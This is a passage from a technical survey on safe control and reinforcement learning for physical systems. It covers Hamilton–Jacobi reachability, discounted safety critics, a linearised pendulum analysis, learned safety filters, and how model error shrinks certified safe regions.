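A policy's entropy is highest when it chooses evenly among all five torques and zero when it always picks the same one. Policies based on the binary critic had high entropy, while the discounted policies that were always safe had low entropy, evidently because a high threshold ruled out many harmless actions.

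The comparison does not isolate the effect of discounting. Episodes lasted at most 200 steps, and 0.9999²⁰⁰ is 0.98, so the discount reduced the weight of a failure by at most 2%. Discounting could make a doomed state's value positive only if the failure was late and shallow. Errors in the learned values probably explain much of the difference, since a γ this close to 1 makes the contraction very weak. The binary critic also had the advantage of the safe seed, although the discounted critic had extra information too, since it received the distance to failure at every step.

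Castellano and colleagues computed the reference region with Mitchell and Templeton's Hamilton–Jacobi toolbox and started the training episodes from states inside it. A user without a model would have to find safe starting states another way. Plots of the learned region during training show it settling inside the reference region. But the algorithm checks the Bellman equation only on sampled transitions, and the theorem about the equation's solutions applies only if the equation holds everywhere.

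#### The linearised pendulum

For a pendulum close to upright, we can find the safe region without a grid or a learner. If we measure time in units of √(length/gravity) and scale the torque accordingly, the linearised equation is

θ̈ = θ + u, with |u| ≤ ū.

Let z = θ + ω. Since the derivative of θ is ω and the derivative of ω is θ + u,

ż = ω + θ + u = z + u.

If z is above ū, then ż is at least z − ū, which is positive, so the excess z − ū grows at least as fast as eᵗ. The angle follows z, because θ̇ = z − θ, and therefore also grows without limit. By symmetry the same happens when z is below −ū. Every safe state must therefore satisfy

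|θ + ω| ≤ ū.

If ū is less than π/2, this condition is also sufficient for any state with |θ| < π/2. The controller applies u = −z, which keeps z constant, and θ then moves toward z without passing it. With ū = 0.5, a pendulum at rest is safe up to 0.5 radians, or 29°, although failure is defined as 90°. At an angle of 1 radian, it is safe only if it is swinging back at a speed between 0.5 and 1.5.

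This system contains the running example. If the controller holds each torque for ln 2 ≈ 0.69 time units, z doubles between decisions and the torque adds u, so z⁺ = 2z + u. With ū = 1, the safe interval for z is again [−1, 1].

### New operators for learned values

Work from 2026 looks for ways to get a contraction without moving the boundary. Lee and colleagues do this for problems with a fixed horizon. An ordinary solver finds the value at time t by looking one time step ahead along the best trajectory. They separate the step in time, Δ, from the step in space, σ:

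V(x,t) = min{g(x), (1 − β)V(x, t + Δ) + β max over u of V(x + σf(x,u), t)}, with β = Δ/(Δ + σ).

The first value on the right is already known when the computation runs backward in time. The second belongs to the same moment as the left-hand side, so each moment requires solving a fixed-point problem, and each round of iteration multiplies the error by at most β. If the two steps are equal, β is 1/2 and seven rounds reduce the error by a factor of more than 100. The solution has been proved to converge to the undiscounted value as both steps go to zero.

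A neural network stores the values for each moment. To reduce the number of states wrongly labelled safe, the training target is the smaller of two estimates, one from the equation above and one from a simulated trajectory.

Lee and colleagues compare their method with MPC-DeepReach, which trains a network to satisfy the Hamilton–Jacobi equation at sampled points and also uses simulated trajectories. In the table, the "false-safe" rate is the share of states labelled safe from which the learned controller fails. The last two columns give the share of two-dimensional slices in which the learned boundary has the wrong number of curves:

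| System | False-safe, Contract2Reach | False-safe, MPC-DeepReach | Wrong curves, Contract2Reach | Wrong curves, MPC-DeepReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical drone | 0.06% | 1.41% | 1% | 1% |
| Quadrotor, 13 variables | 0.24% | 0.14% | no reference | no reference |
| Test system, 40 variables | 3.04% | 0.25% | 27% | 72% |

On the 40-variable system, the method with fewer false-safe states got the boundary wrong more often and found no boundary on 9% of the slices. Such slices take up so little of a 40-dimensional space that a million random test states rarely land near them. A low error rate on random states is therefore weak evidence about the boundary, where the controller has to act correctly.

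These networks handle far more variables than a grid can. *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026) reports close agreement with reference solutions on nonlinear problems with 2 to 50 dimensions. But these methods use a finite horizon, so even an exact solution would include states that fail after the horizon ends.

Solanki and colleagues keep the discount but change the score. A trajectory scores 0 outside a target set and a negative amount inside it, and the value is the discounted sum of these scores over time. Discounting multiplies each score by a positive weight, so it does not change the sign of the total. In the version for avoiding failure, a negative value means failure is unavoidable, and safe states have value 0. But late failures give values only slightly below 0, so a learned approximation has the same difficulty as a risk-based critic.

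The formulation Tabbara and colleagues use for reaching a target safely also preserves signs. It multiplies every margin at time t by γᵗ before comparing them. Positive margins stay positive, so the region is exact for every γ. If the target in the running example is |x| < 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the value at x = 0.999 is still positive, at 0.17. As x approaches 1, the state takes longer to reach the target and the value approaches 0.

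### Filters and learned policies

A computed region can protect a learner from its first episode. A filter does this in the same way as the supervisor of Anevlavis and colleagues, by replacing an unsafe input with the nearest safe one. For a controlled invariant set C = {x : Hx ≤ h} inside K, an input u is safe if

HBu ≤ h − HAx,

which puts the next state in C. With C = [−1, 1] in the running example, the allowed inputs at x = 0.9 are those from −1 to −0.8. The learner can explore freely within these limits and never fails, as long as the model is correct.

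Rao and colleagues describe two drawbacks of filters. A policy that doesn't account for safety keeps driving the system toward the boundary, and the filter's repeated corrections make the motion jittery. The filter can also turn different proposals into the same action. At x = 0.9, it changes every proposal above −0.8 to −0.8, so the results give the learner no reason to prefer any one of these proposals.

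They therefore build safety into the value that the policy maximises. Their method learns a discounted safety value alongside the task value and caps the task value at the safety value, so a high reward cannot compensate for a low safety value. They prove that, under certain conditions, a version for finitely many states converges to the best policy that always stays safe.

They tested a neural version on 11 simulated tasks with an adversary that disturbs the system. The table gives the average reward and, after the slash, the average safety cost for four tasks. The filter in this comparison is a learned one, and PPO-Lagrangian is a standard method that adds a penalty for expected safety costs:

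| Task | Joint value | Safety filter | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 999 / 0 | 1,000 / 0 | 506 / 0.60 |
| Hopper | 3,267 / 0.03 | 1,170 / 0 | 1,074 / 0.97 |
| Walker | 2,870 / 0 | 973 / 0 | 3,963 / 0.25 |
| Walker with a speed limit (v0) | 1,842 / 0.01 | 547 / 0.35 | 1,583 / 1.56 |

The joint value earned much more reward than the filter on the three walking and hopping tasks, but the filter did just as well on the simple pendulum. The joint value's highest average cost on any of the 11 tasks was 0.03. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that neural approximation breaks the strict guarantee, so these low costs are experimental results for particular tasks.

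Learned filters can work with inputs for which computing a polytope is infeasible. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) describes a filter for a racing car that receives over 16,000 numbers about the car's surroundings. The filter worked on tracks outside the training data and on a physical remote-controlled car.

A supervisor can also check a learned policy before relying on it. Hsu and colleagues treat the policy as untrusted and use a model's predictions to decide whether to follow it. This guarantees no violations even if the network is wrong, but the guarantee again depends on the model.

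#### Linear solutions as training data

Solutions for linear systems can also speed up learning for nonlinear ones. With the Hopf formula, the Hamilton–Jacobi value at a single state and time can be computed by solving an optimisation problem when the dynamics are linear and the target is convex. This requires no grid or values at neighbouring states, much as a support function can be evaluated in one direction without evaluating it in others.

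In *Linear Supervision for Nonlinear, High-Dimensional Neural Control and Differential Games*, Sharpless, Feng and colleagues (2024) use such values to train a network for a nonlinear system. The training objective combines the network's distance from the linear solution with its error in the nonlinear equation. The network thus refines a rough solution instead of finding one from scratch. They report improvements in either speed or accuracy on a 50-dimensional game and a 10-dimensional quadrotor model.

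The linear solution only guides the network's training, so it does not have to be safe for the nonlinear system. Guaranteed linear approximations exist, but Sharpless and colleagues note that they are typically too conservative. Using the linear solution only as training data avoids this conservatism, but the final network has no such guarantee.

### When the model is wrong

A proof about a computed region applies to the model used to compute it, and small model errors matter most near the region's boundary. Suppose the true system is x⁺ = 2.1x + u, but the engineer uses the factor 2 instead of 2.1. The computed region is [−1, 1], while the true one is only about [−0.909, 0.909]. A filter based on the model would accept the state x = 0.95, from which failure is unavoidable.

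The engineer can treat the difference as a disturbance w = 0.1x. Over all of K, where |x| ≤ 3, the disturbance can be as large as 0.3. The robust safe region for a disturbance of that size is [−0.7, 0.7], which is valid but smaller than necessary. If the engineer instead bounds the disturbance only inside a candidate region [−r, r], it is at most 0.1r. Solving r = 1 − 0.1r then gives r ≈ 0.909, the true bound.

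The same method works for nonlinear systems. In the units used above, the true pendulum satisfies θ̈ = sin θ + u. We can write it as

θ̈ = θ + u + w, with w = sin θ − θ,

where w is the error of the linearisation. If |w| is at most δ, the controller has to reserve that much torque to cancel it, and the condition becomes |θ + ω| ≤ ū − δ. The bound δ depends on the range of angles that the engineer allows. For ū = 0.5, the results are:

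| Allowed angles | Largest error δ | Certified bound on \|θ + ω\| |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.6 | 0.035 | 0.465 |
| up to 1 | 0.159 | 0.341 |
| up to π/2 | 0.571 | none |

Over the full range of angles, the error exceeds the available torque and the method certifies no state, not even the upright pendulum at rest. A narrower range gives a better bound on θ + ω but excludes larger angles from the start.

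The true pendulum can remain at rest at angles up to 0.524, slightly more than in the linear model, because sin θ is smaller than θ and gravity therefore pulls less strongly. However, the linear model's safe region includes some states that are unsafe for the true pendulum. For example, a pendulum at θ = −1 with ω = 1.49 is in this region because it satisfies |θ + ω| ≤ 0.5. As it swings up toward the vertical, gravity slows it less than in the linear model, and even full braking cannot stop it from passing the upright position and falling on the other side. An energy calculation gives a true limit on ω of about 1.475 at this starting angle.

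Using a new linear model at each point of the trajectory reduces the error but does not bound it. El-Hajj and colleagues use this approach in their goal-reaching controller, and they list the controller's reliance on local linear models among its limitations.

Critics trained in a simulator also depend on a model. Shih, Meier and Rai, in *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*, warn that a safe set computed in advance can become inaccurate on a real robot and lead to dangerous situations. They learn a safe policy in simulation, start the robot with a conservative safe set, and update the set as the robot gathers data about its dynamics. In the running example, an engineer who knows only that the factor lies between 1.8 and 2.2 would start with |x| ≤ 1/1.2 ≈ 0.83. If measurements narrow the range to between 1.95 and 2.05, the region can grow to |x| ≤ 1/1.05 ≈ 0.95.
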